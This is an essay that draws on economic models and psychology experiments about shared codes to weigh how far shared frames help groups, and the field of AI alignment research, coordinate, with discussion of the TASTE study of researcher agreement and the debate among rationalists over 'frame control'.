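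Suppose two departments of a car dealership need to work together. Callers ask about an advertised car, a loan or a repair, and each department can learn only two words for these subjects. In sales, 80% of calls are about advertised cars and 10% about each of the other subjects, so the best code is "advert" and "other". Whoever receives the message has one possibility to check for 80% of calls and two for the rest, an average of 1.2. In the service department, 80% of calls are about repairs, so the best code is "repair" and "other", which also gives an average of 1.2.

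To take each other's calls, the departments need a common code. If they get equal numbers of calls, their best option is to keep either department's code, which raises the average to 1.55 and makes each message less precise. The common code is worth having only if helping each other saves more work than the extra checking adds.

Crémer and his co-authors conclude that a common code suits departments that face similar problems, gain a lot by cooperating and lose little from imprecision. When precision matters more, the departments may do better with separate codes and a translator, such as a manager who knows both. If precision matters even more, they may do best not to cooperate at all.

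Keeping both codes without a translator is risky, because one department counts repairs as "other" and the second doesn't. Crémer and colleagues describe how a similar misunderstanding contributed to the deaths of everyone aboard two US Army helicopters, which two US Air Force fighters shot down over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. Air Force pilots understood "aircraft" to include helicopters, but Army pilots didn't. The Army pilots therefore didn't think they were breaking the rules about who could be in the area, and the fighter pilots expected no American helicopters there.

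A more successful example is the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts where scientists and engineers from different departments struggled to understand one another. In 2002 and 2003 it adopted a common language based on statistical process control, a method of monitoring variation in production. According to the director of its sequencing operations, the groups then coordinated better and managers spent less time on coordination. One manager's account is weak evidence, but the case resembles what Wentworth has in mind because the staff learned new concepts as well as new words.

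The model doesn't cover the case where a wrong frame leaves out an important problem. Everyone in the model already agrees on the list of possible problems, and a code only sorts that list into groups, so a code can be too coarse but can't omit a problem.

### Experiments on shared language

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) watched people build a code from nothing. They seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. One described the cards in a certain order, and the other had to arrange their own cards to match. Each pair did this six times with the same figures.

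The describers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first trial and eight in the last. The number of times they had to speak fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One describer first called a figure a person "who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater". Most of the drop came between the first two trials, so the early effort was already saving words by the second trial. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) lists several other studies with the same pattern.

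The pairs did this together. If a listener couldn't identify a figure, they asked for more detail, and the two worked on the description until both accepted it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could answer. A written explanation can't adjust to its reader in this way, which may be one reason distilling a frame takes so long.

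Larger teams also develop shorthand. *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance* (Reagans, Burt and Liu, 2026) reports on 93 online teams of five. Each member had a set of tangrams, and the team had to find the one they all shared. The typical team sent about 100 messages and took nine minutes in the first round. By the fifteenth, it sent 35 and took little more than a minute. But only about one team in five got that far, and the teams that stayed may have been the better ones.

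Reagans and his co-authors measured jargon by the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the messages. That share rose from about half to three quarters. More jargon was associated with more correct answers while a team's common language was still poor, but not later, when nearly everyone answered correctly. The researchers didn't assign teams to use more or less jargon, so something else about the teams may explain part of the difference.

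### When codes clash

Weber and Camerer, in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), tested what happens when people with different codes have to work together. Each of their 11 main sessions began with two "firms" of two people. In each firm, a manager had to get an employee to pick out eight of 16 photographs of offices in the right order, and the two earned more if they were quick. Over 20 rounds the average time fell from 249 seconds to 48. One pair first described a picture in several sentences about three people looking at charts on computers, and eventually called it "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching".

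The experimenters then merged the firms, so that one manager had to direct an employee from each. The first round after the merger took 130 seconds on average. The manager's original employee slowed down too, from about 48 seconds to 114. Five comparison groups that had three members from the start were no slower than the pairs had been, so the extra person probably didn't cause the slowdown.

These results supply measured numbers for the break-even calculation. The merged firm used three people to do what had taken four, so Weber and Camerer calculate that it had to average 69 seconds or less per round to match the old firms. It averaged 111 seconds over the first five rounds, which put it about 210 seconds behind. Over the next five it averaged 61 seconds, gaining about eight seconds a round. At that rate it would have needed about 26 rounds to make up the loss, but the experiment ended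 after five of them. The group was still getting faster, so it might have needed fewer.

The participants underestimated how much the merger would slow them down. They forecast an average of 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86. Of 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic, even though everyone had seen both firms' times and had recently built a code. They also tended to blame one another. Employees who changed firms rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. People deciding whether to learn a new frame may make similar mistakes, underestimating how long it will take and then concluding that their colleagues are slow.

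The losses needn't be permanent. Crémer and his co-authors cite later experiments in which merged groups eventually did as well as groups that had never merged. Using computer simulations, Koçak and Puranam (2022) found in *Separated by a Common Language* that unlearning an old code is harder than learning a new one. The difficulty is greatest when both sides use the same label for different things, as the Army and Air Force did with "aircraft". So *c* in the break-even formula should be larger for people who already have their own frame, especially one with similar vocabulary.

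### From labels to frames

All these experiments are mainly about names for pictures. If agreeing on "the ice skater" helped people only with that one figure, we would learn little about frames, which people are supposed to reuse on new problems.

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested whether conventions formed in conversation extend to figures the speakers have not discussed. In their experiment, 151 pairs of strangers first described 20 tangrams separately. They then talked about ten other figures, each resembling two of the original 20, and described the original 20 again. Partners now described the same tangram more similarly, although they had never discussed it. The more a tangram looked like a figure they had discussed, the more its description resembled the one they had used for that figure.

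The effect was small, an increase of about 0.03 on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning. The increase seemed slightly larger for figures that pairs had discussed repeatedly than for figures they had discussed once, but the estimate was uncertain. The participants also wrote their first descriptions alone and their last ones for a partner, and that difference alone could have made them choose more obvious words. Still, Ji and colleagues give some reason to think that people who agree on names also come to see things a little more alike.

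Wentworth's claim requires more than these experiments show. The participants had the same pictures and the same goal, and could soon find out whether they had chosen correctly. They didn't have to decide which problem to work on or how to divide it up, and no description could lead them to build the wrong thing.

The closest thing to a clash of frames occurred in Weber and Camerer's merged firms. One new employee angrily told the manager to stop describing people's clothes and say how many people there were. In another session, a manager kept mentioning the coffee mugs in a picture while the new employee wanted to know whether there was a cupboard at the back. Both features were in the picture, but each firm had learned to look for a different one.

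Weber and Camerer suggested a more direct test of this, which would train one pair to describe pictures by the people in them and another by the machinery, then merge the pairs. To test correctness as well, the experimenters could then switch to pictures that differed only in their machinery, so that the pair trained to look at people would share a frame that no longer worked.

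## What the argument implies for rationalists and AI-safety researchers

Wentworth thinks rationalists have already made one large investment in shared frames. LessWrong grew out of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to reason well. *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* argues that much of the Sequences' value came from explaining technical frames accessibly to a small community, whose members could then use them with each other. For example, one of the essays explains "inferential distance", so Raemon can use the term without defining it when warning in *The Coordination Frontier* that people often misjudge this distance.

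Wentworth offers no evidence for this claim, but an experiment could test it. Suppose pairs of strangers have to plan a project together, and pairs in which neither person has read the Sequences take an hour to work out what they disagree about. If pairs with one reader take 50 minutes and pairs with two take 40, the Sequences probably just make individuals better at discussion. If pairs with one reader still take about an hour but pairs with two take 40 minutes, the benefit comes from sharing the frames. The experimenters would have to assign the reading at random, because people who choose to read the Sequences probably already have a lot in common.

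Raemon's experience suggests that the Sequences aren't enough to help rationalists coordinate. The six people who prompted his series presumably knew the community's vocabulary, but they still despaired of coordinating with each other. He thinks rationalists are good at building their own detailed models of the world, but that these models are hard to explain to anyone else. Essays that encourage people to think for themselves may therefore give them more to disagree about as well as a common language.

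Jan Kulveit, who co-founded the rationality organisation Epistea, doubts that the Sequences deserve much of the credit for the community's good work. In a LessWrong comment, Kulveit writes that the essays are useful in many ways, but that the work depended critically on the presence of Yudkowsky and certain others. Matt Goldenberg agreed, but thought it harsh to judge the essays by what happens to people at meetups, since hardly any meetup group makes most of its members successful.

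### Research without a paradigm

Wentworth also hoped that shared frames would help his own field. In 2021 he called AI alignment "preparadigmatic", meaning that most of its researchers didn't yet share a single frame. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who used "paradigm" for what a mature field has in common. According to Wentworth, scientists use a paradigm to decide which questions to work on and what kind of evidence or proof counts as an answer.

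Kuhn's example is the study of light before Newton. Writers on optics couldn't take any common beliefs for granted, so each started again from the foundations and chose his own experiments. They often wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain light.

Wentworth said that alignment research had no paradigm when he wrote, so researchers had to spend at least as much effort justifying their choice of frame as on the technical work. They found it hard to pick projects that would complement other people's and to combine useful results from different projects. With a paradigm, they could have cited a standard reference instead of justifying their frame.

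### How far alignment researchers agreed in 2026

That was five years ago, and the field has since become more organised. Newcomers can now train together in programmes such as MATS and the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program. This could spread a frame in the way Wentworth recommends, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree on which research is worth doing.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this kind of agreement to test whether AI models can judge safety research. They asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then check how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who hadn't been part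 of that discussion. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Preferences between proposals on the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion alone didn't bring researchers' views closer to those of colleagues outside the conversation. They agreed clearly more often than chance only when one of them was very sure, and the 83% agreement rate in those cases comes from just 18 comparisons.

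The study's main figure for human agreement, 77%, applies to a final set of 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues chose pairs that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart, including pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so for each proposal they picked a score at random from the two people in the other discussion pair, and counted the one with the higher score as preferred. The two scores being compared therefore came from different people. The more usual method, which uses only cases where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Both figures describe agreement on cases selected for being clear, so they are weak evidence of how often safety researchers agree in general.

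The 53% figure doesn't prove that the researchers had different frames either. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote all the proposals, and even judges with identical standards would often choose differently between two proposals that were about equally good. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong also calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

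An AI model sorted the disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21%, they weighted or combined importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Both resemble disagreements over frames in Wentworth's sense. But 28% came from misreading, confusing text or uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question, and a paradigm wouldn't help much with those.

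The researchers also had more in common than the field as a whole. They all did empirical work and came from MATS or Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The AI model based its proposals on human ones from the Anthropic Fellows Program, so nobody had to compare an experiment on current models with a mathematical theory of agents. People who do such different kinds of work would probably agree less.

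AI testing also lacks common standards. In a call for new projects, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the "absence of clear risk assessment standards" was creating an urgent problem for policymakers, as companies were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate their risks.

Alignment researchers in 2026 therefore seem to have enough in common to recognise some proposals as clearly better than others, but they don't seem to share a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. One study of ten people can't settle whether they do.

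### Agreeing too early

A paradigm, like any other shared frame, can be wrong. Wentworth writes that if students of optics had all adopted a paradigm that left out something important, they would have made wrong predictions about light. If alignment researchers adopt such a paradigm, the result could be AI systems that don't do what people intended.

Suppose ten research groups can choose among five frames, each with a one in five chance of being correct. If all ten adopt the same frame, there is an 80% chance that none of them is using a correct one. If two groups adopt each frame, and the frames' chances are independent, that chance falls to about 33%.

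If the groups spread out, two may be too few to finish the work even with the right frame. The frames' chances of being correct are also unlikely to be independent, since researchers in one field tend to share unexamined assumptions. If tests raised one frame's chance of being correct to 90%, all ten groups could adopt it with only a 10% risk that it was wrong, and they would be easier to coordinate. So the best time to agree on a frame depends on how well researchers can test it beforehand.

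Telephone engineers were lucky in this respect, because Shannon had proved his theorems before they organised their work around them. Alignment researchers often have to forecast what future AI systems will do, and Baig and colleagues point out that there may be no established truth to check such forecasts against. So a wrong frame could last longer in alignment than in optics, where experiments with light can expose mistakes.

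Researchers could agree on what would count as evidence for or against a technique while still pursuing different approaches. This would help with the disagreements about facts that Baig and colleagues recorded, because both sides would at least know which experiment might change their minds. It would help less when people disagree about how much a problem matters, and it wouldn't give the field a common way to divide up the work. But the field wouldn't have to commit to one unproven frame.

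### Raemon's second look

When Raemon reread his introduction to *The Coordination Frontier* two years later, he still thought the ability to coordinate was among the most important things a society could have. But he wondered whether new schemes were a good way to improve it or "just a shiny distraction" from obvious advice people could already follow.

He had fewer annoying fights over coordination than before, but mostly because the people involved had withdrawn from each other, which he found sad. But he had worked successfully with many of the community's pioneers on smaller, well-defined projects.

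Some of the improvements he listed needed no new theory. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, and Constellation had both opened shared offices in Berkeley, which made it easier for people to start working together or talk through disagreements. To settle a complicated dispute between the two organisations over limited space, Constellation took the unusual step of giving Lightcone 0.75% of its "impact equity", in effect a notional share of the credit for the good Constellation does. Raemon described this as a way for everyone to accept that the dispute had been fair enough and move on.

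Prediction markets and forecasting sites also seemed more useful to Raemon than they had in 2021. When many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, several sites published estimates of the risk, and a colleague collected them on one page, which showed 9% at the time. He found this extremely helpful, presumably because worried people could plan around a common figure without each becoming an expert on Russia.

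Raemon had also come to appreciate microCOVID, an online tool that estimates the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, in units of a one-in-a-million chance of infection. A household can agree on a weekly limit for each person, who can then decide whether to use it for a dinner or a haircut without asking the others. He calls it a coordination tool, and it also fits Wentworth's definition of a frame. It helps people see what to ask and what to ignore, and divides one household decision into several personal ones. Achmiz thought Wentworth's essay lacked an example of a useful frame that somebody made on purpose, and microCOVID is a good candidate. Like any frame, it can be wrong, for instance if a new variant spreads more easily than the estimates account for.

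Raemon thinks microCOVID worked partly because rationalists already had skills such as knowing what they valued and being comfortable with numbers. Other schemes can do without such skills if somebody hides the difficult parts. For LessWrong's annual review of posts, he built a simpler interface for quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same post uses more points than the last. Voters still have to decide what they like, but they don't all need to understand the theory. Hiding the difficult parts can make a scheme easier to adopt than even the clearest explanation would. This approach is less suitable for a research paradigm, because researchers who don't understand the paradigm's approximations can't tell when those approximations stop being accurate.

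When a reader later asked what had become of the sequence, Raemon replied that he had more or less concluded it wouldn't get particular people to stop bickering. He thought much of the answer was to divide problems up so that disagreement didn't matter. But people still have to agree on where to divide a problem, as the cable and encoder teams did, and they need a shared frame to do that.

### Other explanations for failure

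One reader of Raemon's introduction thought he was looking for the problem in the wrong place, because people who really share a goal already coordinate quite well, and those who fail to coordinate usually want different things. The reader's friends had mostly wanted to make a fortune from cryptocurrency. They lent each other enormous sums on trust, sometimes before agreeing on a price, and nobody asked for receipts. Many of them didn't even like each other, but the reader knew of no serious disputes.

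Raemon's retrospective partly supports this, saying that the remaining fights about AI strategy are mostly ordinary ones over aims or how to achieve them. But the traders' success doesn't show that a common goal is enough, since Wentworth's engineers all want a good telephone line and still get stuck. The traders all measured success in money, and two people can agree on a loan without agreeing on how to analyse a technical problem. They also had reputations to protect, and the outcome would have been different in a group whose members had cheated each other.

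Another commenter had helped organise the *Epistea Summer Experiment (ESE)*, a workshop in Prague that tried out new ideas about teaching rationality and about how groups think and coordinate. It took place in 2019, according to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*. The commenter had watched rationalists fail at coordination in experiments there, and thought it would help them more to connect their deliberate reasoning about coordination with the quick intuitions people normally rely on than to use more complex schemes.

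The organisers theorised that rationalists might find this hard because people use beliefs to coordinate with each other as well as to track the truth. Someone who resolves to stop "bullshitting" may lose some of the social habits that make cooperation easy. For example, a person who says exactly how likely a project is to fail may be right and still discourage colleagues who were about to join.

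The organiser described the evidence as rich but drawn from a small sample, and gave no figures. The evidence doesn't contradict Wentworth, but it does mean that the investment he describes takes more effort, because people who can explain a frame but don't use it automatically have only partly learned it. Raemon makes a similar point about emergencies, when people find it hard to apply new principles, and advises groups to establish good policies while things are calm.

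A third commenter thought Raemon had neglected monitoring. The commenter cited Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, and said that arrangements often succeed or fail depending on whether participants can easily check that the others are keeping to them. The same may be true of frames, since the cable team also needed to see that the encoder team was working on crosstalk.

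### Who chooses the frame

Even people who want the same result may want different frames. One of Raemon's readers shows respect for friends by making few plans and almost always arriving on time. A close friend shows it by fitting people in when she doesn't really have time, so she is often late and flustered. They never settled which was better, partly because it was hard to agree on a time to discuss it. Adopting either view would also have required one of them to change and perhaps admit to having been inconsiderate.

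Such cases fit Raemon's view that choosing a frame is a negotiation with winners and losers. The cable team gains if everyone counts bits per second, because crosstalk becomes the encoder team's problem. The stakes can be higher in a research field, where the people whose frame becomes the paradigm wrote the standard references and will find it easier to get students and grants, while others may have to relearn their subject. So a researcher who resists a new paradigm may be protecting a career or may have noticed a mistake, and colleagues can't easily tell which.

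Raemon thinks rationalists often spend longer on these negotiations than they are worth. That may be true when housemates are choosing how to divide the rent, but a long argument could be a good investment when a field is choosing a paradigm it might use for decades.

People can also get their frame adopted without any open negotiation. Rationalists often call this "frame control", a phrase they argued about after the blogger Aella wrote a post on it in 2021. Aella described people, such as abusive parents and cult leaders, who gradually replace someone else's understanding of the world with their own, until the other person no longer trusts their own judgement. She told readers to judge frame control by its effects, whatever the person intended.

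Raemon's *Tabooing "Frame Control"* (2023) tried to replace the phrase with more exact ones, because he thought people used it inconsistently and could easily turn it into a weapon. He separated several kinds of behaviour:

- **Holding a frame** is normal and harmless.
- **Presenting a frame strongly** means speaking with confidence or authority, which can disorient people who hold their own frames less firmly.
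- **Insisting on a frame** means continuing to use it after others have said they see things differently, so that it becomes awkward to talk in any other way.
- **Manipulating a frame** means changing how someone sees a question without their noticing, for instance by shifting the meaning of a word.
- **Coercing someone into a frame** means implying that they will suffer for rejecting it, perhaps by losing their friends.

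These can occur separately, though a guru might do everything on the list. Raemon describes a mother-in-law who keeps asking when a couple will have children, even though they have explained that their careers come first. She is insistent but not forceful or skilled enough to manipulate them.

Raemon's most relevant example is a boss with a clear vision of what the company should do. He cites Wentworth's essay because a strong shared frame lets employees see how their work fits together. The frame can also make it harder for them to think in other ways, even years after they leave the firm and lose the value of its code. Raemon suggests that accepting some of this influence may be part of what they are paid for.

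One commenter rejected much of this analysis, along with the whole idea of frame control. The commenter argued that a guru who has thought about a subject for years will naturally have an answer to every question, that followers are responsible for their own thinking, and that bad arguments are mistakes unless they are meant to mislead. Better evidence of manipulation, in the commenter's view, would be a guru who accepts a correction and repeats the same error to other people the next day. Someone else replied that gurus usually tell their followers they care about them, and that anyone who says this takes on a duty to help those followers reach balanced views.

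The disagreement is partly about what the term "frame control" is for. Someone deciding whether to leave a group may reasonably care only about how it affects them, but a community that wants to accuse or exclude someone needs evidence that others can check, or it will punish people merely for being confident. Raemon agreed that threats should be called threats, and that "frame control" should be kept for cases where controlling a frame is the main thing going on.

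Another commenter pointed out that teaching gives people a frame. A mechanics lecturer explains how objects move without mentioning spirits or anyone's feelings, and sets tests that students have to pass. The commenter considered this basically good, provided students watch for cases where the frame fails. The students have chosen to take the course, and they can check its predictions with a ball and a ramp.

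Students of an alignment paradigm would have fewer ways to check it, so being able to criticise it safely would matter more. According to one commenter, leaders of the cult NXIVM treated every complaint as proof of a flaw in the person complaining. A research group could do something milder by telling doubters they haven't understood the theory yet. Sometimes that would be true, so the group would need to say in advance what result would show the theory was wrong.
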